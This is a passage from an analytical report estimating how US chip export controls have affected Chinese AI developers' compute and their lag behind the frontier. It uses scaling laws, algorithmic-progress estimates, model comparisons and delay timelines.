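| China buys 20–25% of Nvidia's chips and makes none | 2.5–3.2 | 1.4–1.8 times | 0.9–1.1 times |
| China buys 20–25% of Nvidia's chips and makes as many as it does now | 3.4–4.1 | 1.9–2.3 times | 1.2–1.5 times |
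| China has 20–25% of all AI chips | 4–5 | 2.2–2.8 times | 1.4–1.8 times |
| The same share, with world supply expanding to meet demand | 4.5–6 | 2.5–3.3 times | 1.6–2.1 times |

The fourth column assumes that Chinese companies would have rented no chips abroad if they could have bought them freely. The third column's multiple is right only if rentals would have grown in proportion to the chips at home. The controls probably caused much of the renting, since companies that could not import the best chips had a strong reason to rent them abroad. But some would have rented anyway, to serve foreign customers or to avoid building their own data centres. If rentals without the controls had been between zero and their present level, the overall multiple would lie between the two columns.

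The most plausible estimates are that Chinese developers would have had about one and a half to two times their present compute without the controls. These estimates assume that China would have bought close to its old share of Nvidia's chips and still made some of its own. A threefold increase is possible only if several uncertain assumptions all turn out in China's favour. There could also have been little or no increase, if Chinese companies would not have spent much more than they did.

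Uncertainty about how much compute China already has matters almost as much. ChinaTalk's ranges put the total at about 1.1 to 3 million H100e. An estimate of 4.5 million without the controls would be about four times the lower figure but only one and a half times the higher one. Most of that uncertainty comes from smuggling. The more chips smugglers have brought in, the less the controls have reduced Chinese developers' compute.

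## How much capability does extra compute buy?

Without the controls, Chinese developers would plausibly have had one and a half to two times their present compute. How much that would have narrowed the gap depends on the returns to compute. The missing chips have set them back many months if returns are steep, but hardly at all if returns are shallow.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add training compute, and researchers call this regularity a scaling law:

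L = L<sub>0</sub> + kC<sup>−α</sup>

Here C is training compute, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. L<sub>0</sub> is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured α of 0.093. It cites the earlier Chinchilla study, which found 0.154 with different data. At an α of 0.154, doubling compute cuts the avoidable loss (L − L<sub>0</sub>) by 10%, and halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute. At 0.093, doubling compute cuts the loss by 6%, and halving it takes about 1,700 times as much.

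These returns look poor, but slightly better predictions can matter a lot in a long task, where one error may spoil the result. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) approximates the chance of completing a task of T fragments without error as e<sup>−(L − L<sub>0</sub>)T</sup>, where L − L<sub>0</sub> is the model's avoidable loss. By this formula, a model that succeeds half the time would succeed 54% of the time if its avoidable loss fell by 10%, and 71% of the time if it fell by 50%. The approximation simplifies by treating errors as independent.

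Exam results suggest similar returns. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. For a given developer and period, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. At that rate, doubling compute would raise a score of 50% to 56%. Among the larger models of the major developers, however, the multiplier was only 1.6, so returns may be smaller near the frontier.

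On scales like these, each doubling of compute produces about the same improvement, however much a developer starts with. The ratio of two developers' compute therefore matters more than the difference in their chip counts.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Developers also find better model designs, training procedures and data, so reaching a given capability takes less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

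Estimates of how fast methods improve differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts the gain at about threefold a year for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all of training, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. Both estimates come from comparing existing models, whose training compute is often uncertain. Some of the measured gain may also reflect the skill of particular developers rather than general progress.

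A controlled experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found much slower progress. Patel and Han combined public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years, trained small models on these combinations using up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations each, and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data increased compute efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes increased it 3.7-fold. Together, they increased efficiency 1.57-fold a year. This rate is probably too low for frontier models, because the experiment left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and some improvements only help larger models.

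Higher estimates of algorithmic progress may partly count hardware growth twice. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) describes a company that buys more chips and finds that its larger cluster runs at 40% of peak speed instead of 60%. If engineers restore it to 60%, the company may call that a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, even though an outsider has already counted the new chips at full value. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, but he excludes better data and reasoning training.

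### From a compute multiple to months

Suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year. After t years it has grown by g<sup>t</sup>, so it takes ln M / ln g years to grow by a factor of M. If Chinese developers had had M times as much compute, their backward-looking gap would have been shorter by

12 × ln M / ln g months.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The table combines that rate with different estimates of algorithmic progress.

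| Yearly growth at the frontier | g | 1.5 times the compute | Twice | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | 5 | 3.0 months | 5.2 months | 8.2 months | 17.2 months |
| Methods also improve 1.57-fold (Patel and Han) | 7.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| Methods also improve threefold (Ho and colleagues) | 15 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| Methods also improve tenfold (Epoch AI) | 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 7.1 |

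According to the formula, one and a half to two times the compute is worth between one and five months of progress. Extra compute is worth less time when algorithms improve faster, because the frontier then makes the same gain sooner.

Meta's Llama 3.1 models offer a rough check, since Meta released them together in three sizes. On Epoch AI's index, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 115.4 and the 405-billion-parameter model scores 129.0. If Meta trained both on the same amount of text, the larger one used about 51 times the compute, so each doubling of compute added 2.4 points. That equals about two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, or about five months at the earlier pace of 6 points a year. The scores have wide margins of error, but the result falls within the table's range.

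The formula makes several assumptions about how developers would have used the chips:

- It assumes that Chinese developers would have made their largest training runs M times bigger. If they had used the chips to serve more customers, or shared them among more laboratories, their best models would have gained less.

- It assumes that their methods would have been the same. Extra chips might have allowed more experiments or reduced the pressure to be efficient.

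- It leaves the American frontier where it is. If two million H100e had gone to China from the 18 million or so that other buyers now have, and American developers had lost their proportionate share, the frontier would have been about half a month further back at a g of 15.

It also assumes that g is constant, but g has changed. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, so a given improvement was worth fewer months. Growth may slow again. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase in training compute, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months by around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Counting compute alone, a doubling would then be worth 6.5 months, so the same chip shortage would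 cause a longer delay.

### Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 seem to contradict the formula. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and R1 only 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The companies announced the models within a month of each other in early 2025. With 88 times the compute, Grok 3 should have been 14 to 33 months ahead. It scored 138.7 and R1 scored 139.3, which is a tie given the margins of error.

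The tie shows that a developer with about 1% of a rival's training compute can match one of that rival's models. It does not show that extra compute has no effect, because the developers also trained the two models differently. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length before answering, while Epoch AI's score for Grok 3 appears to be for a version that answers directly. Grok 3 mini, a smaller model, scored 140.7 when allowed to reason at length.

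DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1, is a fairer comparison for Grok 3. On a later version of Epoch AI's index, V3 scored 133.1, R1 139.7 and Grok 3 139.1. Reasoning training added 6.6 points for roughly a fifth more compute. Grok 3 led V3 by 6 points, or about a year of progress for models without reasoning training. That is less than the formula predicts for a hundredfold advantage in compute, but it is a substantial lead.

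Team skill and luck may each explain some of the remaining shortfall. Efficiency varies enormously even among models from the same company. Mertens and colleagues found that, after accounting for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. Comparing a single pair of models can therefore mislead. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and scored higher, though Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it used about an eighth of the training compute. Export controls can't explain that difference, because both companies are American.

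The release date matters much more when the models being compared came out further apart. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took about as much training compute as R1 but scored 5.7 points higher. Comparing Kimi K2 Thinking with Grok 3 would mix the effect of extra compute with the effect of nine months of progress in methods.

Compute looks more important in a large sample, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to it. They broke down the improvement from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. The total gain was 2.5 in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. More compute contributed 2.9, general progress in methods 0.7 and differences between the developers 0.3. The remaining −1.3 reflects that GPT-4.5 used compute less efficiently relative to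 OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

The study's estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is doubtful because it is about eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed as the largest known training run. But if GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, more compute would still have contributed about 2.2 of the 2.5. A bigger limitation is that the study left out reasoning models, which have been the most capable models since late 2024.

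### Does algorithmic progress depend on compute?

Doubling compute is equivalent to about five months of progress if only growth in compute counts, and about two months if methods also improve tenfold a year. The right figure depends partly on whether developers can benefit from better methods without adding compute.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this with small models. They started with a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at increasing sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

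So the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The researchers extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that methods had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. They attributed 88% of this gain, measured in logarithms, to two changes that matter more at larger scales: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Ho and colleagues had judged such scale effects negligible.

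If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some measured algorithmic progress should not count in g. A series of ever-larger Transformers seems to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but it shows no yearly gain when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because only its size changes. American and Chinese developers both already use Transformers, so including the 63% would count the growth of compute twice. If all algorithmic progress were of this kind, g would be 5, and doubling China's compute would be worth about five months of progress.

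There is little evidence for this at the scales that matter. The LSTM experiments used less than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, and the conclusions concern runs about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods cannot explain. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking's lead over R1 amounts to about 7 points a year at nearly constant training compute, or half the frontier's pace. Since Chinese developers have evidently improved quickly without larger training runs, two to four months for a doubling of compute is more plausible than five.

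Anthropic's argument that finding better methods takes compute also has some support. Gundlach and colleagues note that a valuable method may look unremarkable in small experiments, so a developer that can't run large ones may overlook it. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who said that many ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme case of dependence on scale with the formula

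capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. As long as T is smaller than A, better algorithms add nothing, and doubling compute quadruples capability. A developer short of chips would then lose twice over, through smaller training runs and through methods it could not exploit. But the paper also suggests another explanation for the experimental results. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large scales precisely because compute was growing. If so, developers with fewer chips might find methods that suit smaller scales, much as DeepSeek designed its methods around the slow links of the H800.

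Whether more researchers could make up for missing chips is another open question. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research staff and research compute. A value above 1 means that a company can readily replace one with the other. A value near 0 means that more staff achieve almost nothing without more compute. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got opposite answers from two models:

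- The first model counts research compute directly and gives an elasticity of 2.58. A Chinese laboratory could then make up for missing chips by hiring.

- The second counts how many experiments close to the size of a frontier model the compute would pay for. It gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hiring would then hardly help.

The data are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". Only two of the observations came from DeepSeek, so the study also provides little evidence about Chinese laboratories.

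### Do smaller developers converge with larger ones?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns will eventually bring models trained on small budgets close to the best. It compares a developer whose spending on compute stays constant with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both developers benefit from cheaper chips and better methods, so their models' losses approach the same minimum and the difference eventually shrinks to almost nothing.

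Fogelson and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier paper, show that this result depends on the measure. Developers' scores must eventually converge if the measure has a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. If the measure rises with the logarithm of compute, the developer whose spending grows faster keeps extending its lead. For a measure with no maximum, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

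They give the example of two software engineers. One checks a model's code every few hours and wants as few failures as possible. This engineer will notice less and less difference between models as their success rates all approach 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task that a model can complete reliably. Task length has no maximum, so this engineer will keep benefiting from the larger model.

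Chinese developers' compute budgets change over time, so it is better to assume a constant ratio between their compute and the Americans'. Suppose they always had a tenth as much compute and equally good methods. With a g of 15, they would always be about ten months behind. The gap would stay the same on a scale like Epoch AI's, but on any fixed test it would shrink towards zero percentage points. Converging benchmark scores are therefore not evidence that compute has stopped mattering.

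Developers' choices about what to improve can also make scores converge. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models companies that choose which abilities to improve as they compete for rankings. It finds that they progress faster where they lag, but that differences between categories persist. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, since it is strong at building web pages but weak at cyberattacks.

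### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Scaling laws for pre-training describe a shrinking share of what frontier developers do. Developers teach models to reason at length through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks whose results a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If so, none of GPT-5's 21-point lead over GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index came from pre-training on more text.

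Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so chips are no less important. R1 showed that the first gains took little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, but they publish too little about it for reliable estimates of the returns. If the early gains were the ones that needed the least compute, the chip shortage may have held Chinese developers back more since 2025 than R1 would suggest.

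The compute shortage may also be smaller for reinforcement learning than H100e totals suggest. During this training, a model spends much of its time generating attempted answers, which is the same kind of work as serving users. The H20 handles this well, so the large stock of H20s in China may be more useful for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and the one that reasoned at length scored 5.7 points higher on Epoch AI's index. That equals about five months of progress at the frontier, although some of the difference came from training. OpenAI's Pro models, which use still more compute for each answer, gained less. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points above GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points above GPT-5.5, with overlapping margins of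 error.

A developer with few chips can generate long answers on a benchmark, which has a limited number of questions, but may not have enough computing power to offer them to millions of customers.

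## How long does a chip rule take to show in Chinese models?

A ban on new chips probably starts to affect new models one to two and a half years after legal sales end, and its effect then grows. In January 2025, supporters of the controls cited this delay to explain DeepSeek's success. The argument was sound then, but it has since become much weaker.

### From announcement to test score

A ban first stops chip deliveries to developers. They then go without the clusters they would have built with those chips, and finally without the models they would have trained on those clusters.

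| Stage | Approximate duration |
|---|---|
| Legal sales end | 6 days to 12 months after the announcement |
| Developers buy and install chips | 6–12 months |
| Developers do research and train a model | 6–18 months |
| Developers release the model | Weeks to months after training |
| Testers evaluate it | Days to weeks |
| Older chips drop out of frontier training | 2.3–4.5 years after their launch |

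Legal sales of the H800 continued for a year after the October 2022 rule. The next rule worked much faster. BIS announced it on 17 October 2023 and planned to apply it from 17 November. Nvidia was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before that date, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023). But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls on its main data-centre chips were "effective immediately" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023).

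The times allowed for installation and for research and training are rough. Large sites can take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia held 81,000 H100e in November 2026, and projects that it will reach 141,000 in early 2028. As an example of research and training time, DeepSeek took seven months to get from V2 to V3. Training runs are also getting about 40% longer each year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

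Evaluating a model adds little to the delay. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the month it was released, and benchmark results for a preview of R1 appeared two months before R1 itself.

A chip ban can first show in Chinese models about 12 months after legal sales end, and should show within about 30, because the chips it blocks would have taken 6–12 months to install and another 6–18 months to produce a model. For the October 2023 rule, that means between October 2024 and April 2026. Older chips age during the same period, so their ageing does not lengthen the delay, but it does determine how severe the shortage becomes.

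### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

DeepSeek's V3 shows what happens when people judge a rule too early.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The first chip rule leaves the H800 legal |
| December 2022 | US officials know that the rule is not working as intended |
| 23 October 2023 | Legal H800 sales to China end |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 |

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). That is less than 2% of the H800s Chinese customers bought while sales were legal. The official training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster, not counting earlier research and experiments.

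DeepSeek-V3 came out 26 months after the October 2022 rule but only 14 months after the October 2023 rule ended H800 sales. It is good evidence that the first rule failed to keep capable training chips out of China, but weak evidence about the second. The second rule could not take away chips that DeepSeek already had, and it barely had time to affect any model before V3 came out.

In January 2025, Heim and Huang argued in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that it was premature to call restrictions on AI chips ineffective, because real restrictions had begun only in October 2023. Brookings drew the opposite conclusion that month, citing DeepSeek's models as evidence against a series of increasingly strict rules. But the later rules in that series had hardly begun to affect what developers could train.

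### Why the effect grows

A ban reduces the flow of new chips, but developers train models on all the chips they have already installed. In the year the A800 and H800 were legal, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, according to ChinaTalk. Together these equal about 155,000 H100 equivalents, and they kept working after the ban.

Tencent, which owns WeChat, had one of China's largest stocks of Nvidia AI chips. In November 2023 its president, Martin Lau, said it had enough H800s to develop its Hunyuan model for at least another couple of generations (Bloomberg Law's *Tencent Stockpiled Nvidia AI Chips for ‘a Couple of Generations’* (2023)). The Jakarta Post's *Tencent says has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but seeking to buy domestic* (2023) reported that he also expected the new restrictions to affect Tencent's cloud services eventually. About two years later, he said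 that chip shortages were limiting cloud growth because Tencent put its own needs before those of cloud customers (DealStreetAsia's *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*). Model benchmarks don't measure the cloud business, where the shortage appeared as Lau had expected.

Old chips also become less useful for frontier work. Epoch AI found that developers still used a chip for one of the ten largest known training runs a median of 3.9 years after its launch, across the five designs in its main analysis. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the newest chip is by then about 6.6 times as fast. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, so the related H800 should drop out of frontier training around 2026, and by mid-2027 at the latest. But Chinese developers may keep using it for longer because they cannot easily replace it.

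The same ban holds China back more with each new generation of chips. FAI points out that the 2023 rule set a performance threshold at roughly the level of the H100. Chinese buyers missed little at first, but the chips above that threshold have kept improving.

Chips kept flowing into China after October 2023 through smuggling and sales of Nvidia's weaker H20. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought in 140,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2024, almost as much as Chinese customers had bought in A800s and H800s during the year those chips were legal. But China's supply did not grow on the American scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than the total computing power of all the chips inside China that spring.

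### An example with two developers

Suppose that developers A and B each have 100,000 H100e when a ban cuts B off. A frontier training run needs 10,000 H100e at that moment, and the requirement grows fourfold a year. A buys enough chips to keep up. After t years, a frontier run needs 10,000 × 4<sup>t</sup> H100e, so B's stock is sufficient until

10,000 × 4<sup>t</sup> = 100,000, which gives t = ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months.

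For those 20 months B can match A's training runs, and the ban appears to have failed. After that, B's largest possible run stays the same size while A's runs keep growing. Counting compute alone, B falls another month behind each month. If both developers' methods also improve threefold a year, B falls behind at a little over half that rate.

The next table changes B's supply or its use of the chips. The last column counts compute alone.

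| B's situation after the ban | Shortage first binds after | B's lag after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Uses 70% of its chips to serve customers | 10 months | 26 months |
| Loses a quarter of its remaining chips each year | 17 months | 24 months |
| Keeps all its chips and gets no more | 20 months | 16 months |
| Rents another 100,000 H100e throughout | 26 months | 10 months |
| Smuggles in 50,000 H100e a year | 26 months | 8 months |
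| Doubles its total supply every year | 40 months | None yet |

If B rents as much compute as it owns, it delays its shortage by only six months, because the compute it needs doubles in that time. To avoid a shortage permanently, B would have to increase its supply fourfold every year. By ChinaTalk's estimates, annual chip smuggling grew about 2.2-fold between 2024 and 2025. Smuggling that grows at that rate can only delay a shortage, unless other sources of compute grow much faster.

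The first row matters because developers rarely use all their chips for training. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically use 60–80% of them to serve models. A company can move some of those chips to training, as Tencent did by putting its own needs first, but that leaves less compute for customers.

### Buying before the ban

Companies often know a rule is coming and stock up. The best-documented case is high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in December 2024. According to RAND, news of the restriction had leaked in July. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Samsung alone supplied China with 11.4 million stacks of this memory, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance deadline. China's total of 13 million stacks was enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

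Buyers of chipmaking tools have had even more time. Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often match American restrictions six months late or not at all, and that Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment in the meantime. The Chinese memory maker CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected BIS to add it to the Entity List, but BIS had still not done so by September 2025. The Atlantic Council attributes a Chinese chipmaking breakthrough to lithography machines that companies had bought from ASML before restrictions took effect.

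Companies that expect a rule can stockpile chips, so China may at first have more chips than it would have had without the rule. Stockpiling also distorts comparisons of purchases before and after the rule, because sales are unusually high beforehand and unusually low afterwards even if buyers end up with the same total number of chips. But it ties up money in hardware that soon becomes outdated, so it only delays a shortage.

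### How long is it reasonable to wait?

Heim and Huang wrote in January 2025 that the controls "haven't yet had time to bite". They gave no date for when the controls would bite, but expected the real test to come when Chinese data centres needed upgrading or expansion. They said the effect would be significant if new models required 100,000 chips for training. China can evidently build clusters of about that size, since Huawei's Horinger site now holds the equivalent of nearly 100,000 H100s. But Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at only 7% of the largest American data centre's.

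Other forecasts had a date, or enough information to work one out.

| Forecast | Date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FAI, January 2025: AI will reach a turning point that makes the controls more important | 2025–2027 | Still open, with no size given for the gap |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, January 2025: AI that surpasses almost all humans will need millions of chips | 2026–2027 | Still open |
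| CSIS, early 2025: the greatest impact will come with the next tenfold and hundredfold increases in compute | About autumn 2026 and early 2028 | No clear widening of the gap by the first date |
| AI Frontiers, July 2025: the gap in chip access could grow, giving American companies better models | July 2026 to July 2027 | The gap in models had narrowed by July 2026 |

The dates for CSIS follow from the growth rate it cites. At 4.6-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 18 months. In a forecast excerpted in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei expected the United States and its allies to lead alone, at least temporarily, if China could not get millions of chips. AI Frontiers doubted the possibility it raised, because the trend of the previous three years pointed the other way.

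On Epoch AI's index, the gap grew from about four months in January 2025 to about eight in December, as supporters of the controls would have expected, since the October 2023 rule should have begun to show in that period. But by July 2026, when the rule's effect should have been larger, the gap had fallen to four or five months. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reported that in September the researcher Samm Sacks still called the gap "narrow and fragile".

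The trend alone doesn't show whether the controls had an effect, and R1 may have been an unusually early success. But none of the dated forecasts had the gap widening and then narrowing. A persistent compute shortage like the one in the two-developer example would have kept widening the gap, unless Chinese developers found more compute or compensated in other ways.

Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that DeepSeek would already have released V4 if there had been no controls. DeepSeek released V4 Pro the following April, which implies a delay of at least seven months. But a model released in September would have missed seven months of improvements in methods, so the gap would not necessarily have been seven months shorter. Patel and colleagues also reported that training on Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, so some of the delay came from the difficulty of switching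 suppliers.

Delay is a reasonable explanation for a lack of visible effects only when it applies to a particular rule and the expected period has not yet passed. The dates below allow 12 to 30 months from the end of new supply.

| Restriction | New supply ends | Effect on models could begin | Effect should be visible by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 chip rule | October 2023 | October 2024 | April 2026 |
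| April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | April 2026 | October 2027 |
| December 2024 memory rule | End of 2025, when Patel and colleagues expected stocks to run out | End of 2026 | Mid-2028 |

The October 2023 rule has now had enough time to affect Chinese models at least somewhat. Its supporters can still argue that the effect will grow as H800s become outdated, but they then need to predict by how much and by when. They can also argue that smuggled and rented chips have kept the gap small, but that is an argument about enforcement, because waiting alone will not cut off those supplies.

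Restrictions on chipmaking need more time to show results than restrictions on chips. Patel and colleagues forecast that, without smuggling, the memory shortage would cut Huawei's output from 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026. That drop would not affect models until developers had used up the compute they already had. The shortage may also shift partly from memory to compute. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

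The November 2026 rule on remote access could work faster than any of these. If Chinese companies lose access to rented chips, they lose compute they are already using and have no stockpile of those chips to draw on.

Loosening the rules would also take time to affect Chinese models. If Beijing had let companies buy H200s in January 2026, the first models trained on them would probably not have appeared before 2027.

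## How much easier is it to follow than to lead?

A developer that repeats a rival's result needs fewer experiments and less compute than the rival did. Chinese developers have mostly been followers since 2022, which may be why their models have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips. This also makes the effect of export controls on the gap harder to judge, because a follower would probably trail by some months even with free access to chips.

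### What a follower saves

A leader doesn't know in advance whether an idea will work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares a breakthrough to the first four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, others know the result is possible and work on reproducing it. They can also skip approaches that the leader tried and dropped, if they hear about those failures. Often they learn the method as well. Chinese developers did not have to invent the Transformer or discover scaling laws, because researchers at Google and OpenAI had already published them.

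Waiting also makes the same result cheaper. Training an image classifier to the same performance cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). The cost fell because chips did more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less computation. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

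A follower can hire people who know how the leader works, but the leader can also hire from the follower, and usually pays more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so hiring has probably helped the leaders more. Followers can also build on others' open-weight models or train on a rival's outputs.

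### The final run and the research behind it

DeepSeek-V3 became famous for how little it cost to train. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) puts the figure at about $5.6 million, a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. But this covers only the final training run, and developers use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs.

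*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the two costs at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up. Denain and Wu estimated OpenAI's spending, while Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Developer | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final runs | Total per dollar of final training |
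|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. If DeepSeek's spending followed the pattern of Z.ai's or MiniMax's, a final run of $5.6 million would imply $25–46 million of research compute in total.

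These figures also give a rough limit on what a follower can save. A follower that knew exactly what to do could skip the experiments and match OpenAI's final runs for about a tenth of OpenAI's research budget. MiniMax seems to have achieved a good part of that saving, but Z.ai achieved little. MiniMax's result is doubtful because it depends on the uncertain cost of a video model. Leaving out its video models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Chinese developers evidently still need many experiments of their own, and a shortage of chips limits how many they can run.

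### Why a lag can stay constant

Suppose that the leader trains its best model with an amount of compute C, which grows by a factor of b each year. The follower always has a fraction r of the leader's compute. Once the leader has reached a capability, the compute needed to reach it again falls by a factor of f each year. The follower reaches the same capability after t years, when the compute it has equals the compute it needs:

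r × C × b<sup>t</sup> = C / f<sup>t</sup>, which gives t = ln(1/r) / ln(b × f).

C cancels out, so the lag doesn't depend on the size of the budgets. If the leader's largest run grows from 100 units of compute to 2,500 over two years, and the follower's grows from 10 to 250, the difference grows from 90 units to 2,250, but the follower is still the same number of months behind.

The value of f can be higher than the rate at which methods improve at the frontier, because it includes whatever the follower gains by copying. Ho and colleagues estimated about threefold a year for pre-training, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives sixfold. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of benchmark scores. For 2023 to 2025, the median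 result is a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold.

The table shows how far behind a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Lag if both budgets stay constant | Lag if both grow fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 10 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 8 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 6 months |
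| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

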